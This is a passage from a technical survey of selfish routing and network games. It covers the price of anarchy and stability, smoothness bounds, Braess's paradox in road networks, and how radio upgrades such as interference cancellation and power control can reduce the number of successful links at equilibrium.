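Finding out whether an upgrade did harm requires comparing *E* with *E′* directly, because a change in the price of anarchy doesn't show whether journeys got faster or slower. The smallest rise comes from an upgrade that slows everyone down, while the road that helps everyone causes a larger one. Pigou's road and the textbook shortcut both bring the price of anarchy to 4/3, but Pigou's road leaves journey times unchanged and the shortcut adds half an hour.

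Another solution is to keep the benchmark fixed. *Improving the Price of Anarchy for Selfish Routing via Coordination Mechanisms* (2012) studies changes to cost functions and divides the equilibrium cost of the changed network by the optimum of the original one. This ratio rises exactly when drivers' total cost does. The changes in the paper increase costs, the reverse of an upgrade. On two parallel roads with linear costs, they reduce the worst-case ratio from 4/3 to about 1.19.

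The ratio also depends on which costs the modeller counts. *Invariant Price of Anarchy* (Shilov, He and colleagues, 2025) considers an access road that everyone must drive along before reaching a choice of route. Adding an hour of access to Pigou's example raises the equilibrium cost from 1 hour to 2 and the optimal cost from 3/4 of an hour to 7/4. The price of anarchy drops from 1.33 to 1.14, although drivers make the same choices and waste the same 15 minutes on average. The paper proposes measuring instead how much each traveller saves compared with the cost at which they would give up the trip. This measure doesn't depend on the access road, but someone has to decide what that cost is.

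The scale of each player's payoffs causes a similar problem. Multiplying one player's payoffs by ten doesn't change that player's preferences or the game's equilibria, but *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (2026) observes that it can change both the optimum and the total at equilibrium. The bounds for linear costs also require that neither *a* nor *b* be negative. In *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026) dropped this condition but kept every cost positive and increasing at all possible levels of use. The price of anarchy then has no upper limit, even with just two players who have two actions each. The change from *E* to *E′* in minutes is the same whether or not the model includes the access road, which is one more reason to prefer that measure.

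### Players who have not settled down

The bounds so far assume that players reach an equilibrium. Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, found that many of them hold without this assumption, because their proofs hardly use it. He called such proofs smoothness arguments.

Let *q* be any pattern of choices, *C*(*q*) its social cost and *O* the social cost of the optimum. Imagine that player *i* alone switches to the action it would have in the optimum, while everyone else stays put, and call the cost it would then pay *D*ᵢ(*q*). A game is (λ, μ)-smooth if, for every *q*,

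$$\sum_i D_i(q)\ \le\ \lambda\,O+\mu\,C(q),$$

with λ positive and μ below 1. Roughly, this means that the players' current choices can't make the optimal actions too costly for anyone who tries them alone. If *q* is an equilibrium, no player gains from its switch, so *C*(*q*) is at most the left side. Moving the last term across then gives *C*(*q*) ≤ λ/(1 − μ) × *O*, which is a bound on the price of anarchy.

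The proof uses only one property of an equilibrium, that no player would gain by switching to one particular fixed action. No-regret players meet this condition on average, because over many rounds each does almost as well as it would have with any fixed action, or better. The bound therefore also applies to their average cost, up to an error that shrinks to zero as the rounds continue, even if their choices never stop changing.

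The proof of the 4/3 bound has this form. The inequality based on the square holds with λ = 1 and μ = 1/4 for any traffic pattern *f*, whether or not it is an equilibrium. When there are only a few users and each noticeably slows a road by joining it, linear delays give λ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3, and the bound rises to 5/2.

After an upgrade, the average cost of no-regret play is at most the smoothness bound times the new optimum. Earlier play cost at least the old optimum, so the cap on how much the upgrade can raise the cost holds whether or not the players were at an equilibrium before.

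Not every bound extends in this way. In some games, players build the links of a network and suffer an infinite cost if it becomes disconnected. This can happen when one player switches to its optimal action while the others keep their current ones, so no finite λ and μ work. For a few users on parallel links with linear costs, the price of anarchy is 4/3 for pure equilibria. But the two coin-tossing users from 1999 each expect a cost of 3/2 instead of 1, so the ratio for the sum of their costs is 3/2.

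Even players who learn from experience do not always achieve no regret. Piliouras and colleagues studied large populations that respond strongly to the delays they have just met. For polynomial costs of degree *p*, they proved that the average cost can reach 2ᵖ times the optimum. At degree 4 that is 16 times, compared with an equilibrium bound of 2.15. Two identical roads that each cost *x*ᵖ show how this can happen. If all drivers switch together from one road to the other each day, each driver's cost is always 1, whereas an even split would reduce it to (1/2)ᵖ. These drivers do have regret, since any one of them would have done better by staying on either road. Piliouras and colleagues also found that the equilibrium bounds can overstate the cost. Some of the equilibria that make the bounds tight for finitely many players are unstable, and players who learn gradually would move away from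 them.

Even small departures from equilibrium matter when the effect of an upgrade is small. Cheng and Jiang (2026), in *How Much Can Approximate Equilibria Change the Social Cost of Selfish Routing?*, let drivers accept routes slightly slower than the fastest. In their example, ten copies of Pigou's network are joined in a row, and each driver takes the constant road in one copy and the congestible road in the other nine. Each driver's route is then only about 1% slower than the fastest, but journeys are 9% shorter than at the exact equilibrium. If drivers tolerate a fraction ε of extra time and costs are polynomials of degree *d*, total travel time can rise or fall by a fraction of about √(*d*ε). For linear costs and a tolerance of 1%, that is about 10% in the worst network. A model that predicts a 5% loss from a new road, like the one for the 1.4 network, therefore relies on drivers being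 quite precise in choosing the fastest route.

### The best equilibrium instead of the worst

When a game has several equilibria, the price of anarchy is based on the worst one, which players might never reach if someone could suggest a better one. *The Price of Stability for Network Design with Fair Cost Allocation*, by Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues, studthe price of stability, which is the social cost of the best equilibrium divided by the optimal social cost. It measures the loss that remains when a planner can propose a pattern of choices but can't stop anyone from deviating from it.

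The price of anarchy and the price of stability can differ greatly. Suppose that *k* users want to connect the same two places and can build a link that costs 1 or one that costs *k*. The users of a link split its cost equally. If all *k* users share the expensive link, each pays 1. A user who moved alone to the cheap link would also pay 1, so nobody gains by moving, and this is an equilibrium with a total cost of *k*. If they all share the cheap link, that is also an equilibrium, and its total cost of 1 is the optimum. The price of anarchy is therefore *k*, and the price of stability is 1.

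The inequality chain works for the price of stability as well, with the best equilibria in place of the worst. In cost-sharing games like this one, Anshelevich and colleagues proved that the price of stability is never more than

$$H(k)=1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1k,$$

which grows slowly, reaching 2.93 for ten users. So if users always reach the best equilibrium, an upgrade cannot multiply the cost for ten of them by more than 2.93.

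An example from the same work shows that an upgrade can come arbitrarily close to this limit. Ten users share a line that costs slightly more than 1, so each pays slightly more than 1/10. The upgrade gives each user the option of a private line, which would cost the first user 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on, down to 1/10 for the tenth. The tenth user saves a little by leaving. The shared line then costs the other nine slightly more than 1/9 each, so the ninth leaves, and the rest follow one by one. In the only equilibrium, all ten pay for private lines, at a total of 2.93, while the optimum is still the shared line. No announcement could prevent this, because there is no other equilibrium to steer the users toward.

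The proof of the limit uses a potential function, like the one for traffic. A link that costs *c* and has *n* users adds *c*(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n*) to the potential, so the potential is at least the total cost and at most *H*(*k*) times the total cost. Each selfish move lowers the potential by exactly what the mover saves. Selfish moves that start from the optimum must therefore end at an equilibrium that costs at most *H*(*k*) times as much. The same argument works from the old equilibrium when an upgrade opens. If users then change one at a time, and only to save money, they end up paying in total at most *H*(*k*) times what they paid before, even if much worse equilibria exist.

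For traffic made up of very many tiny users, the distinction disappears, because all Wardrop equilibria of a network have the same cost. It returns if roads have hard capacity limits. Correa and colleagues describe a version of the textbook Braess network in which each congestible link can hold only half the drivers, and a direct road from start to destination takes *M* hours, where *M* is large. Without the shortcut, half the drivers take each old route, and everyone's trip takes 3/2 hours. With the shortcut, half the drivers may take it and fill both congestible links. That leaves no room on either old route, so the other half must take the direct road. This is an equilibrium because nobody can find a quicker route with space on it, and the average trip takes (*M* + 1)/2 hours, or 5 hours if *M* is 9. The loss grows without limit as *M* increases, even though every cost function is linear.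 The old split between the two routes is still an equilibrium, and Correa and colleagues proved that, with linear costs, a network with hard limits always has at least one equilibrium that costs at most 4/3 times the optimum.

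## Can better radio technology make a wireless network carry less?

Engineers often rate a radio technology by the capacity it gives a network, meaning the largest number of links (pairs of a sender and its intended receiver) that can succeed at once. A working network may carry much less, because finding the best set of links is computationally hard and each sender may decide for itself when to transmit. Dinitz and Parter therefore compared equilibria, rather than capacities, before and after an improvement. They studied four improvements, none of which can lower a network's capacity, and found that each can lower the number of links that succeed under selfish play.

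### When a transmission succeeds

A radio signal fades with distance. In the model, a sender with power *P* produces a signal of strength *P*/*d*^α at distance *d*, where a larger α means faster fading. A receiver picks up its own sender's signal, every other sender's signal and some background noise. The transmission succeeds if

$$\frac{\text{own signal}}{\text{sum of the other signals}+\text{noise}}\ \ge\ \beta .$$

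The left side is the signal-to-interference-plus-noise ratio. The threshold β is above 1, so the wanted signal must be stronger than everything else combined.

Each link is a player that earns 1 for a successful transmission, −1 for a failed one and 0 for staying silent. In the basic game, a sender either transmits at full power or stays silent. Two links can interfere with each other very unequally. A sender close to another link's receiver may drown out that link's signal, while its own receiver, right beside it, still gets a clear signal.

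### Interference cancellation

An ordinary receiver treats all the other signals as noise. A receiver with interference cancellation decodes the strongest signal first, subtracts it, then decodes the next strongest, and continues until it reaches its own sender's. At each step, the signal it decodes must be at least β times as strong as the noise and all the weaker signals together. Cancellation can't lower the capacity, because a link that succeeds without it already has the strongest signal at its receiver. The receiver decodes that signal first and has nothing to cancel.

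Dinitz and Parter's example has four links, no noise, α = 2 and β = 1.1. Receivers 1 and 2 stand at the same point. Sender 1 is at distance 1 from them, and sender 2 is at distance 2 in the same direction. Links 3 and 4 lie on opposite sides of this point, at right angles to that line. Their receivers are 1.47 away from the point and their senders are another 1.5 further out. If every sender uses a power of 1, the signals have these strengths:

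| | Sender 1 | Sender 2 | Sender 3 | Sender 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **At receivers 1 and 2** | 1.000 | 0.250 | 0.114 | 0.114 |
| **At receiver 3** | 0.317 | 0.163 | 0.444 | 0.051 |
| **At receiver 4** | 0.317 | 0.163 | 0.051 | 0.444 |

Without cancellation, link 1 always transmits, because its ratio is at least 1/0.477, or 2.1, and it succeeds whatever the others do. Link 2 then stays silent because it cannot succeed with a signal of 0.25 against interference of at least 1. With link 2 silent, link 3 has a ratio of 0.444/0.368 = 1.21, which is enough to succeed. Link 4 is in the same position, so three links succeed in total.

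With cancellation, receiver 2 can decode sender 1's signal and subtract it. Its own sender's signal of 0.25 then competes with only 0.227 from senders 3 and 4, a ratio of exactly 1.1. Link 2 now always succeeds, so it always transmits. Cancellation doesn't help receiver 3, because its own sender's signal is the strongest it receives. Its ratio drops to 0.444/0.531 = 0.84, or 0.93 if sender 4 is silent. Links 3 and 4 fail whenever they transmit, so they stop transmitting, and only two links succeed.

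The printed proof contains two slips, neither of which changes the result. It gives the interference at receiver 1 as 1/β, or 0.91, instead of 0.48, and it reverses the inequality that makes sender 3's signal the strongest at receiver 3. If every link's regret is at most a small number ε, at least 3 − 11ε links succeed on average without cancellation and at most 2 + 4ε succeed with it. Every such outcome with cancellation is therefore worse than every one without it, as in share-or-grab.

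The capacity of this network is 3 with or without cancellation, just as the optimum stays the same in the textbook version of Braess's paradox. Capacity rises in a larger network that consists of two copies of the four links and one copy of links 1 and 2 alone, with the three groups placed far apart. (The threshold must be slightly below 1.1, to allow for faint signals from the other groups.) In the lone pair, cancellation raises the number of successful links from one to two. Across the whole network, it raises the capacity from 7 to 8 but lowers the number of links that succeed in equilibrium from 7 to 6.

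### Power control

Power control lets a sender choose any whole-number power up to the maximum. This can't reduce the network's capacity, since every sender could still use full power. The old equilibria also remain equilibria, because a link's payoff depends only on whether it succeeds, and with ordinary receivers, lowering its power never improves its own chances. But power control can also create new equilibria that are worse.

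In the example, α = 3, β = 1.1, the maximum power is 2 and there is again no noise. Sender 1, receiver 1, sender 2 and receiver 2 lie on a line in that order, with gaps of 2, 2 and 1. Receivers 3 and 4 are on either side of sender 1, each at a distance of 3.5, and their senders are 4.5 beyond them.

When every active sender uses full power, link 2 always succeeds because its receiver is close to its sender. Receiver 1 is halfway between senders 1 and 2 and receives both signals at equal strength, so link 1 would fail, and it stays silent. Links 3 and 4 then succeed with a ratio of 1.5, so three links succeed in total.

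Once senders can choose their power, link 2 can lower its power to 1 and still succeed easily. Link 1 can then succeed at power 2. But sender 1 is closer to receivers 3 and 4 than their own senders are, so links 3 and 4 fail even at full power. Only links 1 and 2 succeed, and no link can do better by changing its own power.

This equilibrium may look less contrived with a small penalty for energy use, which gives link 2 a reason it otherwise lacks to choose a lower power. Link 2 then strictly prefers power 1, link 1 transmits at power 2, and links 3 and 4 drop out. The good equilibrium disappears because link 2 would no longer use full power there. In a network of battery-powered devices, this example could therefore be as bad as the one for cancellation, with every new equilibrium worse than the old one.

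### Power control on top of cancellation

The two technologies hurt performance most when power control is added to a network that already has cancellation. With ordinary receivers, a sender never gains by lowering its power. With cancellation it sometimes does, because a receiver may be able to decode a stronger signal, remove it and then decode the weaker one. The equilibria that existed before power control was added may therefore no longer be equilibria.

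Dinitz and Parter built a network around a long chain of links whose receivers are all at one point. Each sender in the chain is twice as far away as the one before. With α = 2, its signal arrives a quarter as strong as the previous one but three times as strong as all the fainter ones combined. That ratio exceeds β = 1.5, so a receiver can decode and remove the signals one after another, strongest first, until it reaches its own.

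Two pairs of short links are closer to the shared point. In each pair, receiver 2 is halfway between senders 1 and 2, while receiver 1 is close to sender 1 only. If everyone must use the maximum power of 2, receiver 2 gets both signals at equal strength and can't separate them, so the second link stays silent. The first links of the two pairs reach the shared point with strengths of 0.2 and 0.1. The receivers there can decode the 0.2 signal first because it is about twice as strong as all the others combined. They can then decode the 0.1 signal and work through the chain, so every link in the chain succeeds.

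Power control lets the second link of each pair break its tie by using power 1 when its neighbour uses 2, or 2 when its neighbour uses 1. All four short links then succeed in every pure equilibrium. Their signals reach the shared point with strengths of 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.05. The strongest is now weaker than the other three combined, so the receivers there can't decode even the first signal, and the whole chain fails.

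With 20 links in the chain, successes drop from 22 to 4. The loss has no upper limit, but it grows slowly, in proportion to log Δ, where Δ is the length of the longest link divided by the shortest distance between any sender and any receiver. Each extra link has to be twice as long as the last, so in a chain of 20 the longest link is over half a million times as long as the shortest, a far wider range than most radio networks have. In a more realistic chain of five, successes drop from 7 to 4.

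It is less dangerous to add both technologies at once to a network that had neither. In another example, with six links, doing so lowers the number of successes from four to three in one bad equilibrium. Adding cancellation to a network that already has power control can cause the same drop.

### A lower threshold

The fourth improvement lowers the ratio a receiver needs to decode a signal. Any set of links that met the old threshold also meets the new one, so the capacity can't fall.

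The paradox can occur with only three links. In this version of Dinitz and Parter's example, scaled to give round distances, α is 2, every sender has power 1 and the noise is 1/36. Sender 1, receiver 1, sender 3, receiver 2 and sender 2 are on a line in that order, with a distance of 2 between neighbors. Receiver 3 is at a distance of 3 from sender 3, at a right angle to the line.

Suppose the threshold is slightly above 4. Even when the others are silent, link 3 has a ratio of (1/9)/(1/36) = 4, which is too low, so it doesn't transmit. Links 1 and 2 each have a ratio of 4.5 and succeed. If better receivers lower the threshold to 1.01, link 3 always succeeds, since its ratio is 1.03 even with both of the others transmitting. But sender 3 is as close to receivers 1 and 2 as their own senders are, so links 1 and 2 now fail. The number of successes falls from two to one, again under all no-regret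 behaviour.

In these examples, the improvement lets a link succeed that previously had no reason to transmit. That link gains one success, but its neighbours together lose more than one. Similarly, a driver who takes Braess's shortcut saves less time than the other drivers lose.

### How much can the network lose?

Except when power control is combined with cancellation, the loss is at most a constant factor, which doesn't grow with the number of links or their lengths.

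| Upgrade | Successes in the example | What gets worse | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 3 → 2 | every outcome | constant factor |
| Power control | 3 → 2 | the worst outcome | constant factor |
| Both at once | 4 → 3 | the worst outcome | constant factor |
| Power control added to cancellation | 22 → 4 | every pure equilibrium | in proportion to log Δ |
| Lower threshold | 2 → 1 | every outcome | constant factor |

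The proofs measure interference by affectance, which is the share of a link's tolerance that one other sender uses up. If link *v* receives its own signal at strength *S*ᵥ and the noise is η, it can tolerate interference of *S*ᵥ/β − η. A sender *w* whose signal arrives with strength *S*_w has an affectance on *v* of

$$a_w(v)=\min\left\{1,\ \frac{S_w}{S_v/\beta-\eta}\right\}.$$

Without cancellation, a link succeeds exactly when the affectances on it add up to at most 1. In the four-link example, sender 1 uses up 79% of link 3's tolerance and sender 4 uses 13%, so link 3 can just succeed. If sender 2 also transmits, it adds another 40% and link 3 fails.

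Under the old technology, some round must have had at least the average number of successes. The argument starts with the set *A* of links that succeeded in such a round. In any no-regret play under the new technology, at least about half of all attempts succeed. If half of the links in *A* transmit at least half the time, they alone make at least |*A*|/4 attempts per round on average, so the average number of successes can't have fallen by more than a constant factor.

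The other possibility is that most links in *A* transmit less than half the time. Such a link earns less than 1/2 on average. If it could have succeeded in more than three quarters of the rounds, it would have earned more than 1/2 by always transmitting, so it would have regret. The other senders must therefore have blocked it in at least a quarter of the rounds. Their total affectance on it in those rounds was at least 1, because otherwise the link could have succeeded even with the old technology.

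We still need to show that a few senders can't silence many links in this way. Because the links in *A* all succeeded together, each received a total affectance of at most 1 from the others, so on average each also caused at most 1. At least half of them must therefore cause no more than 2 each. A set is called amenable if each member causes only a limited total affectance on the rest. *On a Game Theoretic Approach to Capacity Maximization in Wireless Networks* (Ásgeirsson and Mitra, 2010) proved that any sender outside an amenable set also has only a limited total affectance on it. Links that can all succeed together must be well spread out, so an outside sender can be very close to only one or so of their receivers. It is never much closer to the other receivers than some sender already in the set, whose total affectance is limited.

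If the average affectance on each quiet link is at least 1/4, and each transmission causes at most a constant total affectance, then the number of transmissions must be at least a constant fraction of the number of quiet links. At least about half of these transmissions succeed.

For α = 2 and β = 1.1, the constants in these steps multiply to about ten thousand, while the examples lose only a third or a half. Dinitz and Parter left the exact worst case open. The bound for a lower threshold also assumes that each link's signal is at least twice as strong as it would need to be to overcome noise without interference. When cancellation is added to existing power control, they prove only a limit on how far the new worst outcome can fall below the old worst, although they state the theorem with the same limit relative to the old best.

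The extra log Δ for power control on top of cancellation comes from the limit on how many signals a receiver can cancel. Each signal it decodes must be at least β times as strong as the next, and the strongest and weakest possible signals differ by a limited factor, so the number of cancellations grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of that factor. Power control can break up these chains of cancellations, as in the example above, but it can't destroy more successes than the chains made possible.

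### What the price of anarchy had already shown

Researchers bounded the price of anarchy of the basic game, with one power level and ordinary receivers, before anyone compared technologies. As Ásgeirsson and Mitra recount, Matthew Andrews and Michael Dinitz proved in 2009 that a planner could achieve at most about Δ^(2α) times as many successes as the links do in equilibrium. For α = 3 and Δ = 10, that factor is a million. Dinitz extended the bound to no-regret behaviour a year later. Ásgeirsson and Mitra reduced the bound to a constant when the planner must use the same power for every link, and to a multiple of log Δ when the planner may choose the powers.

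An upgrade can cut total welfare by at most a factor of the new price of anarchy, so a constant price of anarchy means that lowering the threshold can cut welfare by at most a constant factor. The same reasoning gives a much weaker bound for the other upgrades, because Dinitz and Parter proved that the price of anarchy grows in proportion to log Δ with either cancellation or power control. In one of their examples, a planner can make a set of nested links all succeed at once by grading their powers, but a short link in the middle, transmitting at full power, keeps all the others from succeeding. The price of anarchy is high there because the links miss the gains that power control makes possible, not because they do worse than before. A direct comparison of equilibria is needed to show that either upgrade alone can cut welfare by at most a constant factor.

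Ásgeirsson and Mitra also simulated the game. They placed 200 senders at random in a square with sides of 100, each with a receiver at most 10 away, and had every link learn by a simple no-regret method. Play settled within 30 to 40 rounds. For one layout they also looked for the best possible set of links, under three rules for setting the power:

| Power of each link | Most links that can succeed | Average number that did succeed |
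|---|---|---|
| The same for all | 77 | 73.9 |
| Proportional to the square root of its length | at least 97 | 84.4 |
| Proportional to its length | 94 | 44.9 |

With equal powers, the links reached 96% of the optimum. If they did as well after an upgrade, the upgrade could reduce the number of successes by at most about 4%, far less than in the constructed examples. In the last row, making power proportional to length raises the optimum from 77 to 94 compared with equal powers, but lowers the actual number of successes from 73.9 to 44.9. Longer links transmit with more power under this rule, and one of them can drown out many short ones. The change isn't strictly an upgrade, because the new rule replaces the old powers instead of adding to them. The result also comes from a single layout with a threshold of 0.5, lower than Dinitz and Parter allow. Even so, an engineer who chose between these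 two rules by capacity alone would have picked the one under which fewer links succeeded. Dinitz and Parter left open how often their four upgrades do harm in random networks, and which layouts are at risk.

### More stations to choose from

Other researchers have found similar effects in games where performance rises smoothly with signal quality. *A Braess Type Paradox in Power Control Over Interference Channels* (Altman, Kamble and Kameda, 2008) studies mobile phones that can divide their power among several base stations, each on its own frequency. A phone's data rate is proportional to the sum of its signal-to-interference ratios at the stations. Each phone has one station it reaches best.

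Suppose two phones each have a power of 8, and the noise is 1. All the power a phone sends to its own station arrives. If none of the power it sends to the other station arrives, each phone uses its own station and gets a rate of 8. Now suppose half of the power sent to the other station arrives. It is still optimal, and still an equilibrium, for each phone to use only its own station, but there are now two more equilibria. In one, each phone uses only the other's station and gets a rate of 4. In the other, each phone sends 15% of its power to its own station and 85% to the other's, and gets a rate of 1.8.

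Altman and colleagues state that the phones lose at the divided equilibrium no matter how weak the extra connection is. But with two phones, their formula for the share of power a phone sends to its own station turns negative when the connection is weak. With the numbers above, neither bad equilibrium exists unless at least 30% of the power gets through.

The equilibrium at 1.8 is also unlikely to last. If one phone sends slightly more than 15% to its own station, the other does best to send everything to its own, and both soon reach a rate of 8. If it sends slightly less, they end up at 4. Altman, Jiménez and colleagues, in *Coordination games over Collision Channels*, found the same pattern of three equilibria when each phone must pick a single channel, and showed that the one in which phones randomise is unstable in a large population. The equilibrium at 4 is stable, so phones that start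 out on the wrong stations can get stuck there, but phones that already use their own have no reason to switch.

Marina (2013), in *Braess-Type Paradox in Self-optimizing Wireless Networks*, reports that letting 100 users choose freely between two access points cuts their total data rate from 160 to 109 megabits per second. One access point gives each user a fixed rate, and the other divides its capacity among its users. This is weaker evidence because the 160 doesn't come from an equilibrium. It is the total when 20 users have the shared access point to themselves. Each of them gets four times the rate of the other 80, who would switch if they could.

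### Freedom to use several channels

A transmitter that can spread its power over two channels has more options than one that must pick a single channel. Perlaza, Lasaulce and Debbah (2011), in *Equilibria of Channel Selection Games in Parallel Multiple Access Channels*, compared the two cases for transmitters that share one receiver. They proved that, with two transmitters, two channels and signals far above the noise, the single-channel game has an equilibrium at least as good as the only equilibrium with spreading.

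In one example, two transmitters have a power of 100 each, and the noise is 1. Transmitter 1's signal reaches the receiver at full strength on channel A and at half strength on channel B. Transmitter 2 is closer, and its signal arrives at double strength on both. If each must pick one channel, transmitter 1 can take A and transmitter 2 can take B, and neither gains by switching. Their data rates are then 3.33 and 3.83 bits per second per hertz of bandwidth.

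When spreading becomes possible, transmitter 2 moves a quarter of its power to channel A. Its rate rises only from 3.83 to 3.91, because A is already busy, but transmitter 1's rate falls from 3.33 to 0.78. Transmitter 1 can't recover by moving to channel B, which is even worse for it. The total falls from 7.15 to 4.69. The single-channel game has a second equilibrium, with the channels swapped, and its total of 6.66 is also well above 4.69.

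Rose, Perlaza and Debbah (2011), in *On the Nash Equilibria in Decentralized Parallel Interference Channels*, gave each of two transmitters its own receiver. In their simulations, both the best and the worst equilibrium were always better when each transmitter had to use a single channel than when it could spread its power across channels. In *Power Allocation Games in Wireless Networks of Multi-antenna Terminals* (2010), terminals that can vary their power over both time and antennas do only slightly worse than those that can vary it over antennas alone. *Braess's Paradox in Wireless Broadband?* (Adams and Yoo, 2023) considers a related question for regulators, who decide how much spectrum to license and how much to leave free for anyone to use.

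### Knowing when the signal is strong

A radio signal's strength also varies from moment to moment, and a sender that can measure it can wait until the signal is strong. Hsu and Su (2010), in *Random Access Game in Fading Channels with Capture*, showed that knowing the signal strength can make selfish senders use more power to carry the same traffic. In their game, each sender must deliver a certain average number of packets and tries to transmit as rarely as possible. When several transmit at once, the base station can still receive the strongest signal if it exceeds each of the others by a given factor.

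Suppose two senders share a channel, and when they clash the receiver can still decode the stronger signal if it is at least twice as strong as the other. If the senders don't know their own signal strength and transmit at random moments, this happens in two thirds of clashes, under the standard model of fading in cities. If they do know it and each transmits only during the better half of its moments, both signals are strong in every clash. The signals are therefore closer in strength, and one is at least twice the other in only a third of clashes. To deliver a total of 0.58 packets per time slot, uninformed senders must each transmit 40% of the time and informed senders 50%.

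A planner could tell both senders to ignore their measurements, but neither will do so on its own, because a sender improves its chances by transmitting when its signal is strong, whatever the other does. Hsu and Su found no such loss in the simpler model where every clash destroys all the packets involved, because the relative strength of the two signals doesn't matter there.

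## How large can the loss be, and can it be detected?

The price of anarchy caps the harm from an upgrade, but not if links can clog arbitrarily abruptly. In that case, the size of the network sets the limit. To measure the harm directly, researchers use the Braess ratio, which is a network's equilibrium cost divided by the lowest equilibrium cost achievable by closing some of its links. A ratio of 1 means that no closure would help. In the textbook version of Braess's paradox, closing the shortcut cuts the travel time from 2 to 3/2, so the ratio is 4/3. In the 1.4 network, it is 2.00/1.90, or about 1.05.

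With a single origin and destination, the Braess ratio cannot exceed the price of anarchy, so it is at most 4/3 if travel times are linear in traffic. It can also be far lower. In Pigou's network with *x*ᵖ on the short road, the price of anarchy grows without limit as *p* increases, but the Braess ratio stays at 1 because the trip still takes an hour if either road closes.

### Three links that quadruple everyone's cost

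The shortcut in Braess's own network does more harm when travel times rise more steeply with traffic, but it can at most double the trip time. If the two congestible links in the textbook version take *x*ᵖ instead of *x*, the trip takes 1 + (1/2)ᵖ without the shortcut and still takes 2 with it, so the ratio of the two times approaches 2 as *p* increases. To get ratios above 2, Roughgarden designed a family of larger networks called Braess graphs. The first is Braess's network, and each later one has one more unwanted link.

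The third has a start S, a destination T, six junctions and three units of traffic. These are the costs, with straight-line increases chosen for simplicity:

| Link | Cost |
|---|---|
| S to *v*₃, and *w*₁ to T | 0 up to 3/4 of a unit of traffic, then rising to 1 at one unit |
| S to *v*₂, and *w*₂ to T | 0 up to 3/4, then rising to 2 at one unit |
| S to *v*₁, and *w*₃ to T | 0 up to 3/4, then rising to 3 at one unit |
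| *v*₁ to T, *v*₂ to *w*₁, *v*₃ to *w*₂, and S to *w*₃ | 1 |
| *v*₁ to *w*₁, *v*₂ to *w*₂, and *v*₃ to *w*₃ (the new cross links) | 0 |

Before the cross links open, there are four routes: S–*v*₁–T, S–*v*₂–*w*₁–T, S–*v*₃–*w*₂–T and S–*w*₃–T. Each carries 3/4 of a unit, so the congestible links still have zero delay. Every route includes exactly one link with a delay of 1, so everyone's total delay is 1.

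When the cross links open, the first driver to take S–*v*₂–*w*₂–T has a cost of zero. Others follow, and the congestible links fill up. Traffic settles at one unit on each of the three routes that use a cross link, where the costs are 3 + 0 + 1, 2 + 0 + 2 and 1 + 0 + 3. Every driver now has a cost of 4, and the old routes also cost 4, so nobody would gain by switching back. A planner would have left the cross links empty and kept the cost at 1.

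The example relies on links that go from free to costly when traffic rises by a third. Roughgarden also used the same layouts with smoother costs, replacing each congestible link's cost by a multiple of *x*ᵖ. With *k* cross links, closing them all then cuts the cost by a factor of

$$\frac{k+1}{1+k\left(\frac{k}{k+1}\right)^{p}}.$$

The best choice of *k* for each power brings this factor close to the cap from the price of anarchy:

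| Highest power of traffic | Cross links closed | Factor by which the cost falls | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.60 | 1.63 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.88 | 1.90 |
| 4 | 2 | 2.15 | 2.15 |

Two badly placed links in a network with four junctions between S and T can therefore more than double travel times under the degree-4 functions common in road models.

### Limits set by the size of the network

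The Braess graph with *k* cross links has *n* = 2*k* + 2 nodes, counting S and T, and the cross links multiply everyone's cost by *k* + 1, which is *n*/2. Roughgarden proved that no network with *n* nodes and a single origin and destination has a Braess ratio above *n*/2, rounded down. In *Stronger Bounds on Braess's Paradox and the Maximum Latency of Selfish Routing*, Lin, Roughgarden and colleagues (2011) proved a sharper limit, conjectured by Hisao Kameda, that closing *k* links can cut the equilibrium cost by a factor of at most *k* + 1. A single new road can therefore at most double everyone's travel time, however sharply travel times rise with traffic.

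In the theorem behind this limit, only new links that share no junction with one another and touch neither the origin nor the destination count. A new road that leaves the common origin or enters the common destination therefore cannot slow drivers down. New roads that all meet at one interchange can at most double the travel time, however many there are.

Improving existing roads needs a separate argument. Lin and colleagues also proved that the travel time at equilibrium is at most *n* − 1 times the longest trip under any other traffic pattern. After any upgrade, drivers could still follow the old traffic pattern, and its longest trip would take no more time than before. An upgrade therefore cannot multiply the equilibrium travel time by more than *n* − 1.

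The proof of the *k* + 1 limit compares the equilibrium traffic *f* in the full network with the equilibrium traffic *g* without the *k* extra links. Let *d*(*v*) be the shortest travel time from S to junction *v* under *f*, and *d*\*(*v*) the shortest travel time under *g*. The aim is to show that *d*(T) is at most (*k* + 1) × *d*\*(T).

A link is heavy if it carries more traffic under *f* than under *g*, and light if *g* uses it at least as much as *f* does. An alternating path leads from S to T by going forward along light links and backward along heavy ones. Such a path must exist. If none did, the junctions reachable from S by these steps would form a set that excludes T. Every used link out of that set would be heavy and every used link into it would be light, so the net traffic leaving the set would be greater under *f* than under *g*. That is impossible, because the same number of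 drivers travel from S to T in both cases.

Along this path, *d* stays at or below *d** until the path crosses an extra link. Going forward from *v* to *w* on a light link, congestion is no worse under *f*, so

$$d(w)\le d(v)+\ell(f)\le d^*(v)+\ell(g)=d^*(w).$$

When we go backward on a heavy link from *w* to *v*, *d*(*w*) equals *d*(*v*) − ℓ(*f*), because drivers use the link under *f*. Under *g*, *d**(*w*) is at least *d**(*v*) − ℓ(*g*), and ℓ(*g*) is at most ℓ(*f*). So *d*(*w*) is again at most *d**(*w*).

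The backward step fails on an extra link, since drivers under *g* don't have it, and *w* may be much closer to S than *v* is. But *d*(*w*) is at most *d*(*v*), and *v* lies on a route that drivers use under *g*, so *d**(*v*) is at most *d**(T). Each crossing of an extra link therefore adds at most *d**(T) to the amount by which *d* can exceed *d**. After *k* such crossings, *d*(T) is at most (*k* + 1) × *d**(T). In Braess's network, the alternating path goes from S to B, backward over the shortcut to A, and on to T. It crosses one extra link, so *d*(T) is at most twice *d**(T).

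### Two groups of drivers

The limits of *n*/2 and *k* + 1 no longer hold once two groups of drivers travel between different places. Lin and colleagues describe a network with 20 nodes and two groups, each with one unit of traffic. At first, the travel time is 1 for drivers in group 1 and 0 for those in group 2. Adding one link with zero travel time raises these times to 9 and 13.

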